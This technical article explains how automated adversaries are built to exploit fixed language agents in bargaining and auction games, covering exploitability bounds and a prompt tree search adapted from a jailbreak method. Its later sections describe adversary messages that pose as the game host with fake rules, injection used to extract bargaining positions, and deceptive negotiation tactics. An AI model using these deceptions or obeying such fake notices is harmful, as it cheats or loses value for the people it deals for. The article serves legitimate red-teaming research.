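# Building automated adversaries against language agents in strategic games

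## What exploiting a fixed language agent means

A language agent is a large language model that acts in a task by reading what has happened so far and writing a message, a decision or both. People now delegate strategic decisions to these agents, such as how to bargain over a price or bid in an auction, where another player can profit from the agent's mistakes. The usual test is a series of matches against ordinary opponents. A harsher test is an automated adversary, an opponent that a search or training procedure has optimized against one particular agent. The adversary's winnings are evidence of how much the agent can lose to a player who has studied it.

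The idea is older than language agents. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against simulated robots that had learned their games by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes, while a blocker trained against that particular runner won 86%. The trained blocker never stood up, and won by lying in positions that led the runner's control policy to make bad moves. Language agents can be exploited in a similar way. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had models divide 100 units in a bargaining game in which each side bears a cost of 30. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the opponent's average surplus rose from 20.5 to 65 after an automated search over the opponent's instructions. A surplus of 65 means that GPT-OSS-120B settled for 5 of the 100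 units and lost 25 after its cost. It would have lost nothing by refusing every offer.

Here, "the target" means the language agent under test, whose weights, prompt, settings and tools are fixed. "The adversary" means the opponent optimized against it.

### Games, strategies and payoffs

In a strategic game, each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. The payoff is a number that the rules assign when play ends. An episode is one complete play of the game, from the first move to the payoffs. Players often cannot see everything. A poker player, for example, knows her own cards and the bets but not the other hand. What a player has observed so far is her information state. A strategy assigns a probability to each legal move at every information state the player might reach. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li,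 Schultz and colleagues, 2026) sets out these definitions for games in general and allows a strategy to depend only on what the player has observed.

A language agent fits the definition fairly well. Its information state is the text in its context, which contains the rules, its own private facts, and the messages and moves so far. The model turns that text into a probability distribution over replies and samples one. Fixing the weights, prompt, sampling settings and tools therefore fixes the strategy, even though individual replies still vary. In the games of Wang and colleagues, a turn can contain a free-form message, a structured action such as an offer or an acceptance, or both. Payoffs depend directly only on the actions, but messages can influence how the other player acts.

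### Best response and exploitability

Write τ for the target's strategy, σ for an adversary's strategy, and U(σ, τ) for the adversary's expected payoff when the two meet, averaged over the chance events of the game and the random draws of both players. A best response to τ is a strategy that makes this payoff as large as possible:

BR(τ) = a strategy σ that maximizes U(σ, τ)

A high payoff does not yet prove a weakness in the target, since some seats at the table are simply better than others. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a natural mark to count from. The value of the game, v, is what the adversary's seat earns on average when both sides play as well as possible. A player in that seat can always secure v, and a perfect target never concedes more. Exploitability is the excess that a best response wins:

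Expl(τ) = (max over all σ of U(σ, τ)) − v

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the target plays optimally against a worst-case opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it from the target's side, as the value of the game minus what the target gets against a best response, which gives the same number. Bargaining and other games where both players can gain from a deal are not zero-sum, so they need a different reference value, which the tester chooses when setting up the test.

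Often nobody knows the game's value v. The common remedy is to have the target play each of the two seats and average what a best response wins against it. The values of the two seats are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the tester does not have to solve the game first. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use this average in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* and describe it as the expected return of a worst-case opponent that plays each seat half of the time.

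A strong all-round opponent can win much less from a flawed agent than a best response to that agent would. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) states formally that an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability but may, in exchange for that safety, forgo the entire gain available against a flawed opponent. Timbers and colleagues measured this loss in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, where a near-perfect strategy won 30% of the possible reward from a weak learned player.

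### The target as part of the environment

Once the target is fixed, only one player still has decisions to make. Gleave and colleagues write out the reduction. Let s be the state of the game, a the adversary's move and b the target's move. The rules T give the odds of each next state from s, a and b together. Since the target draws b from a fixed distribution τ(b | s), that draw can move into the rules:

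T′(next state | s, a) = sum over b of τ(b | s) × T(next state | s, a, b)

The payoffs change in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem in which each action leads to a random next state with fixed odds, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The adversary doesn't know those odds in advance, because they depend on how the target behaves, and has to learn them by playing.

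A conversation maps directly onto a decision process. *Value Probes* (2026), a work on auditing language models, treats the transcript so far as the state, the auditor's next message as the action, and the target's randomly sampled reply as the transition. The reward is a judge model's score, which the payoff replaces in a strategic game.

The reduction requires a target that doesn't change. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains opponents against frozen copies of Solly, an agent that plays the bidding game Liar's Poker. These opponents could be small networks because a frozen copy presents a stationary problem. A target that updated its weights or carried notes from one episode to the next would present a new problem every time.

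The adversary sees only part of the state. The target may hold private information, such as a hand of cards or the lowest price it will accept. In Trust-and-Split, a coin-dividing game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), each player's hidden hand determines whether a coin is worth 1 or 10 to that player, and the hands are revealed only after both players have proposed a split. Many models also write private reasoning before they answer, and the opponent receives only the answer. Even a paying customer may not see the full reasoning. Foster (2026) notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that the commercial providers he used return only summaries of it. The adversary also can't see any memory the target keeps between rounds or, in a black-box test, the target's weights and prompt.

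The reduction still holds when some facts are hidden, because the adversary can treat everything it has observed so far as its state. Given that record, the target's next visible move has fixed odds, averaged over whatever the record leaves out. Hidden facts do lower the most that any adversary can win. In poker, an adversary playing a best response knows exactly how the target plays every hand but not which hand the target holds this time. This is why Timbers and colleagues withhold the target's cards from their search while giving it the target's move probabilities.

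### Why free text puts the exact answer out of reach

In a small game, a computer finds the best response by walking the whole game tree. It works backwards from the endings, and at each of the adversary's information states it picks the move with the highest expected payoff, given the target's known probabilities. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc hold'em. Rudolph and colleagues wrote exact calculations for five larger games, including a form of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. These games have millions of information states, and a calculation takes under two minutes on commodity hardware. The tree walk is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit game, which has about 10^160.

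The number of possible free-text messages exceeds these figures within a sentence or two. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B. There are therefore 201,088^n possible messages of n tokens. Three tokens allow about 8 × 10^15 messages, more than the number of decision points in limit hold'em. Thirty-one tokens, perhaps two dozen English words, allow more than 10^164, which exceeds the figure for no-limit hold'em.

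Most of these strings are gibberish, and many of the sensible ones are effectively equivalent, so the count overstates the number of meaningfully different messages. But even with only ten sensible continuations at each token, there are 10^31 possible messages of that length. The tree is still too large to walk, and the target's replies multiply the branches further. The walk also requires the probability of every reply the target might give. For a model that reasons before it answers, that probability is a sum over all the reasoning it might have written.

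The difficulty disappears in games with few moves and no messages. Foster's experiments use a one-shot game with two actions for each player, so the best response is the action with the higher expected payoff, given how often the target chooses each action.

### What a found exploit proves

Every practical method searches a limited set of strategies, its adversary class. Call the set C, and let σ̂ be the adversary that the method returns. Then

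U(σ̂, τ) ≤ (max over σ in C of U(σ, τ)) ≤ (max over all σ of U(σ, τ))

The left-hand step holds because σ̂ belongs to C, and the right-hand step because C is part of the set of all strategies. Subtracting v throughout gives

measured exploitability = U(σ̂, τ) − v ≤ Expl(τ)

If an adversary's true expected payoff is 0.3 above the value of the game, the target's exploitability is at least 0.3. If a search finds no adversary that does better than the value of the game, it shows only that exploitability is at least zero, which is true of every target. Neither result gives an upper bound, except the trivial one that no adversary can win more than the largest payoff in the rules. The lower bound depends on the true expected payoff, which an average over a limited number of episodes can exceed by luck.

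Timbers and colleagues tested such bounds on crude poker players whose exact exploitability they could calculate. They compared an adversary trained with search and reinforcement learning to local best response, which searches less deeply and relies on a hand-made poker rule. The amounts below are in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, summed over both seats.

| Target | Exact | Learned adversary | Local best response |
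|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

All four measured figures are below the exact ones, as they must be, and each method does better against one of the two targets. With a language agent there is no "Exact" column, so a tester who ran only one method could miss a third of the loss without knowing it.

Failed searches need the same caution. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could train an adversary to beat an early version of their agent but not the later ones. They attribute this to a lack of signal, since an adversary that never wins has nothing to learn from. The agent still had weaknesses, as it could beat Stockfish, a public chess program, only up to level 5. Piche and colleagues trained an adversary against their own agent, which answers greed with greed, and the adversary ended up cooperating. They present this as an empirical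 result, not a worst-case guarantee. For Solly, the trained opponents' average reward fell from about 1.0 against an early copy to about 0.25 against more advanced ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, since the method stayed the same throughout, but the inequality also allows for the possibility that the training missed more of the advanced copies' weaknesses.

### A worked example

Suppose the target plays repeated rock-paper-scissors and always cycles through rock, paper, rock, scissors. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the value of the game is 0 per round.

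One adversary only counts how often each move appears. It finds rock in half of the rounds and paper and scissors in a quarter each. Its best fixed answer is paper, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock would earn 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. Another adversary uses the order of the sequence to predict each move, so it wins every round and earns 1.0 per round.

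Both numbers are correct lower bounds on the exploitability of the same target. The bound of 1.0 is known to be tight here because the rules cap winnings at 1 a round, so the bound of 0.25 is too low by a factor of four. An adversary that remembers only the target's last throw earns 0.75. It can predict rock after paper or scissors, but after rock it can't tell which of the two is coming. Its best choice there is scissors, which wins half the time and ties the rest. If the target instead cycled through rock, paper, scissors, all frequencies would be equal and the counting adversary would earn 0, while the one that follows the sequence would still win every round.

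*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in repeated matrix games. A best response to the opponent's true strategy is the upper limit, and a best response to the observed move frequencies is a realistic limit for a player who has only the history. The second limit is right for an opponent that draws each move independently, but a player may be able to exceed it when the opponent's moves follow a sequential pattern, because the history then contains information that the frequencies leave out.

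Current language models have habits of this sort. Foster had six of them play matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. In the symmetric version, the models reasoned before they answered and nearly always took whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, did so in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Because Foster varied the listing order, the models still picked each action about half of the time overall, which looks like perfect mixing. An opponent who counted only the overall frequencies would find nothing to exploit, but one who also knew the listing order would earn 2 units under the game's payoffs, compared with 1.5 from equilibrium play.

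Giving the models a random-number tool helped only partly. Foster used half of each model's replies to pick the opponent's better action and the other half to score it. Against four of the six models, that action still earned the opponent about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff. The game is not zero-sum, so these gains are not exploitability in the strict sense, but the same lower-bound reasoning applies.

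### Three ways to build an adversary

Three methods are in use. The first searches over the instructions the adversary receives or the messages it sends and keeps those that earn the most, leaving the adversary's model unchanged, as Wang and colleagues did in their bargaining game. The second uses reinforcement learning to change the adversary's weights, as when Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. In the third, a language model analyzes the target and writes a strategy against it, for instance as program code. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method for opponents that are themselves programs.

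Each method searches a different class of adversaries, so three methods run against the same target will usually give three different lower bounds. If all three figures are true expected payoffs in the same game, the highest is the best bound.

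## Setting up the test: the target, the allowed moves and the score

A tester can compare lower bounds from different methods only if every adversary faced the same target in the same game under the same scoring rule. The tester makes these choices before any search, because each can change the result more than the choice of adversary does.

### Freezing the target

The record of a target starts with the exact model version, which a commercial model's name may not identify. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) lists changes that can alter a model's output over time: further training, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning, a new system prompt, and different software or hardware for running the model. Any of these can change the probabilities of the target's replies, which make up its strategy.

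An adversary search run against Claude Code in the spring of 2026 could have optimized against several targets without the tester noticing, because Anthropic changed the coding agent during that time. Anthropic reported that on April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt to make replies shorter. Together with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. Anthropic had also changed the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. Each change reached a different part of the traffic at a different time, and the company's own evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems users reported.

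The record of the target should include its system prompt, because a few added lines can turn a loss into a gain. GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 units per episode to the adversary that Wang and colleagues built, but gained 7 once its prompt included a short list of rules drawn from earlier losses. Reasoning effort belongs in the record for the same reason. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where language agents shop for customers, GPT-5's customers lost 44% of their welfare in one setting when the agent received 100 search results instead of three. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in that experiment, so the figure applies only to that level of effort.

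Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature t, the model raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/t. Suppose a target plays matching pennies by writing a single token, with a win scoring 1 and a loss −1, and favors heads by 60 to 40 at temperature 1. An adversary that always bets on heads earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round. At temperature 0.2, the odds of 1.5 become 1.5^5 ≈ 7.6, so heads comes up 88% of the time and the same adversary earns about 0.77. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, chose this temperature for a competition between negotiation agents because GPT-4o-mini followed its prompts more faithfully there. Lowering the temperature to make an agent more reliable can therefore also make its play more predictable. The effect is harder to predict for a model that reasons before it answers, because its reasoning is also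 sampled randomly.

Tools also change a model's strategy. Without the random-number tool, the models Foster tested let opponents gain 16 to 56 percent over their equilibrium payoff. Opponents still gained when the models had the tool, but much less.

If the target learns from memory kept between episodes, an adversary could lose early episodes on purpose to teach it a habit to exploit later. Segura et al. (2026), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that language agents can influence how their co-players learn and steer them toward exploitable outcomes in games such as matching pennies and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The tester can either wipe the memory after every episode or treat the whole series as one long episode that always starts from the same stored memory.

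The record should also include the wording of the rules, the order of the options in the prompt, the target's seat and the date. To detect unannounced changes to the target model, a tester can send the same short prompt at intervals and compare the probabilities of the first output token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* investigates this check. If the provider withholds probabilities, the tester can run a cruder check by playing the target against the same unoptimized opponent before and after the search.

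### What the builder may know

The rules specify what information the adversary receives during play, but the builder's access to the target during construction is a separate choice. A company testing its own agent can read the agent's prompt, weights and private reasoning, and still produce an adversary that receives only public messages. As long as the adversary never receives the target's private information, the builder's access doesn't change the target's exploitability, only how close the search gets to it.

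| Access | What the builder gains | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and payoffs | The target's replies to whatever the adversary tries | Prompt and message search, reinforcement learning on the adversary's own weights, strategies that a language model writes from transcripts |
| The target's prompt | Its goals, limits and instructions | The same methods with a better starting point, or a rehearsal copy if the model is public |
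| Output probabilities | The odds of each next token | Tree search that uses the target's odds, and exact best responses in small games |
| Weights | Private copies that never change, and gradients | Gradient-based search for effective messages, plus everything above |
| Restarts from mid-game | Many continuations of the same position | Direct comparison of moves at one position, and tree search |

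Access to the target's move probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If a target chooses evenly between two moves, an estimate from n sampled replies has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 replies. One reply with log probabilities gives the move probabilities directly, provided the move is a single token and the target doesn't reason first. In small games, the full set of probabilities also allows an exact best response, which Li and colleagues compute by linear programming.

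Restarting the target from a chosen turn is easier than it looks because a language agent's state is mostly its transcript. A tester who controls the transcript can resend it up to that turn and sample a new reply. The tester must also restore any other state, such as the target's private notes or the state of a tool.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure the value of information. In its experiments, 13 language agents bargain against a fixed, simulated negotiator whose behavior is fully specified, so dynamic programming can find a best policy against it. The agents bargained with no help, with the correct probabilities for the simulator's hidden traits, and with the traits themselves. The differences in payoff separate the effects of poor inference, unavoidable uncertainty and failure to act on correct information.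 A tester could similarly measure how much the target's prompt helps an adversary by building the adversary once with the prompt and once without it.

### The split of 100, and whose payoff to optimize

In the bargaining game of Wang and colleagues, two players split 100 units, and each has a cost of 30. They alternate for at most ten turns. If they agree, each player's surplus is its share minus 30. If they don't, both receive zero and neither bears the cost. Every agreement therefore creates 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 units of surplus, however they split the 100 units.

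The rules hide each player's cost from the other, but the cost is 30 in every episode. A search that keeps the highest-earning instructions will tend to settle on ones that suit a cost of 30, so the adversary can end up using information it should not have. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new price limit, urgency and stance for their simulated negotiator in each episode.

Write U_A for the adversary's expected payoff and U_T for the target's. In a zero-sum game U_T = −U_A, so raising the adversary's payoff, lowering the target's and widening the gap between them are the same goal. In the split of 100 they come apart, because a refusal destroys 40 units. Suppose the adversary makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and the target accepts at these rates:

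| Adversary demands | Target accepts | U_A | U_T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 80 | 50% | 25 | −5 | 30 |
| 95 | 30% | 19.5 | −7.5 | 27 |

An adversary demands 60 when optimized for its own payoff, 80 when optimized for the gap between its payoff and the target's, and 95 when optimized to hurt the target.

Only the demand of 60 is a best response, because a best response maximizes the player's own payoff under the rules of the game. The other two demands are best responses in a different game, where the tester has replaced the adversary's payoff with −U_T or with the gap. Minimizing U_T is a legitimate way to find out how much damage a saboteur could do if he ignored his own payoff. But against a target that never accepts a loss, the saboteur's best plan is to refuse every deal, which holds the target to zero without revealing any mistake it made.

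Profit is the more natural objective for a counterparty in a market, and the tester can report U_T alongside it. A best response may leave the target better off, as happened when the adversary trained by Piche and colleagues ended up cooperating.

### Choosing a reference value

In the split of 100, the refusal payoff is the most informative reference value, because the target can secure it with no skill at all. Agreed surpluses sum to 40. If the adversary gets more than 40 in an episode, the target has taken a loss that it could have avoided by refusing. The same holds for averages. If a fraction q of episodes ends in agreement, then

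U_T = 40q − U_A ≤ 40 − U_A

so an average adversary surplus above 40 means an average loss for the target. The threshold of 40 also applies to two other games that Wang and colleagues use: a sale in which the buyer's value is 80 and the seller's cost is 40, and a joint project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player.

An adversary can average below 40 even when the target accepts deals that leave it worse off than refusing. Against GPT-5.2, the adversary averaged 39.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1. These sum to 26, or 40 × 0.65, so 13 of the 20 episodes must have ended in agreement. In those deals, the adversary gained about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. The seven episodes without a deal pulled the adversary's average below 40 and hid these losses. A tester should therefore report the target's own average and the share of episodes in which it did worse than by refusing.

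A gain over an unoptimized opponent is weaker evidence, because the adversary can achieve it while the target still earns more than it would by refusing. Suppose the unoptimized opponent always proposes an even split, for a surplus of 20, and the optimized one demands and gets 69 units. The adversary has gained 19, but the target still earns 1 more than it would by refusing. The gain against GPT-5.2 was similar, at 18.85, but that target lost 13 per episode.

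Li and colleagues use a definition of exploitability for games in general that takes the most each player could earn by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, subtracts what it earns now, and averages the result over the players. A positive term for the adversary's seat means that the opponent originally sitting there was not playing a best response. The gain may reflect that opponent's weakness rather than the target's, and a tester can inflate it by starting from a weak opponent. Comparing the adversary's score with the original opponent's is still a useful check that the optimization achieved something, and it works in games that nobody can solve.

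An equilibrium payoff is a natural reference when one can be derived from theory, but games that aren't zero-sum may have many. In the split of 100, suppose the target refuses any surplus below x. The adversary then does best to offer exactly x, and if it never offers more, the target gains nothing by changing its rule. These strategies form an equilibrium for every x from 0 to 40. The adversary's equilibrium surplus can therefore be anything in that range, so the tester has to name one equilibrium and justify the choice.

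*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), for example, studies supply-chain bargaining with a buyer whose type is private, and adopts a published equilibrium in which rational players agree within two rounds whenever a deal can benefit both. It also uses refusal as a second reference, tracking contracts that leave a party worse off than no deal. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat each language agent as a single strategy, estimate the payoffs when the agents meet, and find the equilibria of that smaller game. These equilibria are relative to the agents included, and may no longer be equilibria once a newly trained adversary is added. In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium gives each seat the same payoff, the value of the game, so the reference is unambiguous.

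The target's payoff from refusing to play is a poor baseline in auctions. In Wang and colleagues' sealed-bid auction, the item is worth 30 to both bidders, and the loser pays nothing. If the adversary's surplus is above 25, it won with a bid below 5. The target earned nothing, as it would have by staying out, but it could have earned about 25 by bidding slightly more than the adversary. Here it makes more sense to compare the target's result with what it could have earned against the same bid.

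*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares language agents' play with computed equilibria. The agents play auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit. All of these games are simple enough to solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The paper compares the agents' outcomes with the equilibrium predictions and also tests the agents against rational and adversarial opponents. The agents deviated systematically from the predictions. They conceded too much, gave in to pressure and to anchoring (an extreme opening figure that pulls later offers toward it), and often reached inefficient outcomes. The paper concludes that the agents, though fluent, still use exploitable strategies.

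That conclusion depends on the adversarial opponents, because a deviation from equilibrium does not by itself show that an opponent can exploit it. A matching-pennies player who shows heads 70% of the time breaks even against an opponent who plays 50–50, so the player's average outcome looks perfect. But an opponent who always bets on heads earns 0.4 per round. In a public goods game, by contrast, contributing more than the equilibrium amount may leave both players better off.

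### Messages that pose as the host

Wang and colleagues let their adversary write anything, and several of its successful messages imitated notices from the game's host. Some made a losing split look like a winning one by misdescribing how the interface displayed the shares. Others described fake scoring rules that favored quick acceptance, or fake limits that made a very low bid seem compulsory. Wang and colleagues write that the adversary did not rely primarily on prompt injection, which means planting text that a model obeys as an instruction. Their own classification gives some reason to doubt this, since four of the six groups of messages they describe for the split of 100 involve fake protocol notices, fake evaluation rules or false technical claims.

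The practical reason to count such messages as moves is that a deployed agent will deal with counterparties who can write whatever they like, and it can lose real money to a fake notice. Wang and colleagues therefore define an adversary by its effect on payoffs, whatever its messages look like. Prompt injection also appeared in a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, where 253 people wrote prompts for agents that then met in about 120,000 negotiations. The entry that claimed the most value used injection to make opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It didn't win overall because the ranking also included opposing agents' ratings of the encounter, on which it placed in the bottom 4th percentile.

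One objection to allowing messages that pose as the host is that they test instruction-following rather than strategy. In game theory, players know the rules and can't change them by talking. A target that accepts 5 units because of a fake scoring rule may be bargaining sensibly under the rules it believes apply. It can't tell whose text to obey, and clearer speaker labels might fix that without changing how it bargains. The test may also make the deception easier, because the host's real instructions also reach the target as text, and a notice about an evaluation is more plausible when the target really is in one.

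*Magentic Marketplace* suggests that vulnerability to persuasion and vulnerability to prompt injection are partly separate. In its experiments, businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, and persuasion (fake credentials, invented reviews, scares about competitors) was tested separately from prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely resisted persuasion but was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger form of injection. GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model gave in to both, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both almost completely. A single combined score would have hidden these differences.

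A tester should report two scores, one with impersonation allowed and one without. One workable rule is to classify messages by whether the player is speaking for itself. A player's claims about its own costs, deadlines or alternatives count as ordinary moves, even when they are bluffs. Messages that claim to come from the host, the scorer or the software, or that misstate the rules, count as impersonation.

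Each score needs its own search, because an adversary whose impersonating messages are deleted after the search was never optimized to win without them. The restricted adversary is also legal in the unrestricted game. If it scores higher there than the unrestricted adversary, the unrestricted search was incomplete, and the higher score is the better bound for both games. The drawback is that a person or model has to judge which messages break the rule, whereas Wang and colleagues' procedure needs no judge.

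### Malformed replies

Language agents sometimes produce a reply that the game's software can't read as a legal move. Wang and colleagues exclude episodes with such replies to study manipulation under valid play, though they also state that an invalid offer in the split of 100 counts as an automatic rejection. The choice can greatly change the adversary's score. Suppose the adversary earns 65 in each of 10 episodes, and the target's reply is malformed in another 10. The adversary's average is 65 if the malformed episodes are excluded and 32.5 if they count as refusals.

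Excluding invalid episodes also undermines the lower bound. The bound requires the adversary's payoff U(σ, τ), but the average over valid episodes estimates its payoff given that nobody broke the format, which can be higher. A search that ranks adversaries by this conditional average will favor those that confuse the target into breaking the format when bargaining goes badly, since those episodes are then excluded from the score.

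Scoring only episodes that ended a certain way can reverse a comparison. In Vaccaro and colleagues' multi-issue negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more points overall because they reached more deals, but fewer points when only completed deals counted. Excluding malformed episodes also affects targets unequally. Garcia et al., in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters struggle to keep to the required format in negotiations, so small models will usually have more episodes excluded.

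The cleaner solution is to write the consequence of a malformed reply into the rules before the search starts and apply it to both players. The rule could be, for instance, one retry and then a refusal. The rate of malformed replies can then be reported as a separate result. Zhang and colleagues report rule-breaking this way, as the share of all episodes that contain an invalid action, a price out of bounds or an offer that breaches the agent's own limit.

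## Searching over prompts and messages

A language model plays differently under different instructions, so a tester can build an adversary without training anything. The tester picks a capable model and searches for the instruction that makes it earn the most against the target. The adversary class is every strategy the model will follow under some instruction.

### Profit-driven tree search

Wang and colleagues adapted their search from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that make a chat model break its safety rules. The original method uses a language model to judge how well each prompt worked. Wang and colleagues don't need a judge because the game software already calculates the adversary's surplus, which they use as the score.

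The search starts from a plain seed instruction. It explains the rules, gives the adversary its role and private value, sets the format for moves and asks for the highest possible payoff. It also mentions that there is no need to reveal private information. The search can rewrite how the adversary talks and bargains, but it leaves the format for moves alone. The steps are:

1. Put one or more seed instructions in a pool.
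2. Write several variants of every instruction in the pool.
3. Have each variant play a set number of episodes against the target, and average the adversary's surplus.
4. Rank the variants by average surplus, keep the best few as the new pool, and drop the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2. After the last round, return the instruction with the highest average.

Wang and colleagues wrote three variants of each instruction (branching 3), kept the best four (width 4) and ran five rounds (depth 5). GPT-5.2 played the adversary against all six targets. Each episode lasted at most ten turns in total across both players.

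In the published pseudocode, each round ranks only the new variants and drops the instructions they came from, even if those scored higher. A bad round can therefore make the pool worse, and the search returns the best instruction from the last round, which may not be the best it found. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which evolves prompts for text games, avoids this by keeping a permanent pool of the top prompts so far. An older instruction that stays in the ranking should play new episodes each round, since otherwise it could stay there until the end because of one lucky average.

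### How many target replies the search needs

A full pool of four instructions produces 4 × 3 = 12 variants per round, so a five-round search scores at most 60. A search that starts from a single seed scores 3 + 9 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 48, because the pool takes two rounds to fill.

The rest of the cost depends on the number of episodes per variant. Wang and colleagues give a symbol for this number but no value, so the table uses assumed values of 5 and 20. The target speaks at most five times in a ten-turn episode.

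| Episodes per variant (assumed) | Episodes in all, at most | Target replies, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 6,000 |

The adversary's model has to write about as many replies as the target, and generating the variants takes a little more compute. Four games and six targets require 24 separate searches, or 7,200 episodes under the lower assumption and 28,800 under the higher one.

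A tester can save episodes by running a few with every variant and then running more with only the best ones. Testing twelve variants for 20 episodes each takes 240 episodes. If all twelve play five episodes and only the best six play another 15, the round takes 60 + 90 = 150 episodes, and the four variants kept at the end have still played 20 each.

### What the search earned

After each search, Wang and colleagues played both the seed adversary and the optimized one for 20 fresh episodes. The table shows the adversary's average surplus before and after optimization.

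| Target | Split of 100 | Auction | Sale | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.15 | 29.1 → 60.26 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.45 | 14.49 → 20.49 | 25.65 → 48.75 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.85 | 6.8 → 24.05 | 24.55 → 48.5 | 17.25 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.25 | 9.15 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.25 | 16.0 → 37.75 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 → 42.4 | 4.45 → 27.35 | 19.68 → 40.5 | 19.75 → 30.0 |
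| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 → 39.1 | 7.62 → 16.8 | 17.85 → 36.75 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The search raised the adversary's surplus in all 24 cases. In the split of 100, the seed adversary earned between 20.25 and 22 against every target, which is close to an even split. A test against ordinary opponents would have given the six models similar scores. After the search, the adversary's surplus ranged from 39.1 to 65.

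In 12 of the 18 cases outside the auction, the adversary's average was above 40, the point beyond which the target would have done better by refusing. One of the 12, Kimi-K2 in the sale, was borderline at 40.5.

Against GPT-OSS-120B, the search got close to the most that any adversary could earn. The joint project is worth 70 to the adversary, so its surplus can't exceed 70, which it gets when it contributes nothing and the target pays the full 100. The adversary averaged exactly 70, so this happened in all 20 episodes. The cap in the split of 100 is also 70, and the search reached 65, so a better adversary could earn at most 5 more. Against GPT-5.2, the same gap is 30.9, and the results don't show how much of it a better adversary could win.

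GPT-5.2 held up best in three of the four games, but the adversary was also GPT-5.2. It may be a harder target, or it may just be good at seeing through messages that it would write itself. A second search with a different adversary model would help distinguish between these explanations.

Wang and colleagues print a 95% confidence interval for each increase, but all 24 intervals are centered on the final surplus. For GPT-5.2 in the split of 100, the increase is 18.85, while the printed interval runs from 25.28 to 52.92, centered on the final surplus of 39.1. Subtracting the seed adversary's 20.25 from both ends gives an interval of roughly 5 to 33 for the increase. The seed adversary's own sampling error would widen that slightly. The interval is so wide because 13 of the 20 episodes ended in deals worth about 60 each and the other seven in refusals worth nothing, which gives a standard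 deviation of about 29 and a margin of about 14 either way.

The targets may also have been less fixed than the method assumes. Wang and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same service, note that it may send requests to different providers, which can change a model's behavior.

### The tactics it found

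Wang and colleagues grouped the optimized adversary's messages by similar wording and had a language model label the groups. In all four games, the adversary sent messages in which it posed as the host. The tester chooses whether to count such messages as legal moves. Most of the other tactics would be familiar to a human negotiator.

In the split of 100, the adversary opened with a lopsided demand and offered a few similar splits, all in its own favor. It also asked for the target's lowest acceptable share, which a truthful target would have revealed. In the sale, the adversary claimed to have a cheaper offer elsewhere and little time to decide, which made refusal look riskier for the seller than it was. In the auction, it suggested that both sides bid modestly and then bid more than it had suggested, so the target's restraint let it win at a low price. In the joint project, it claimed a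 firm limit on its own contribution or talked the target into committing first. The target couldn't check what the adversary was contributing, because neither side sees the other's contribution until the end.

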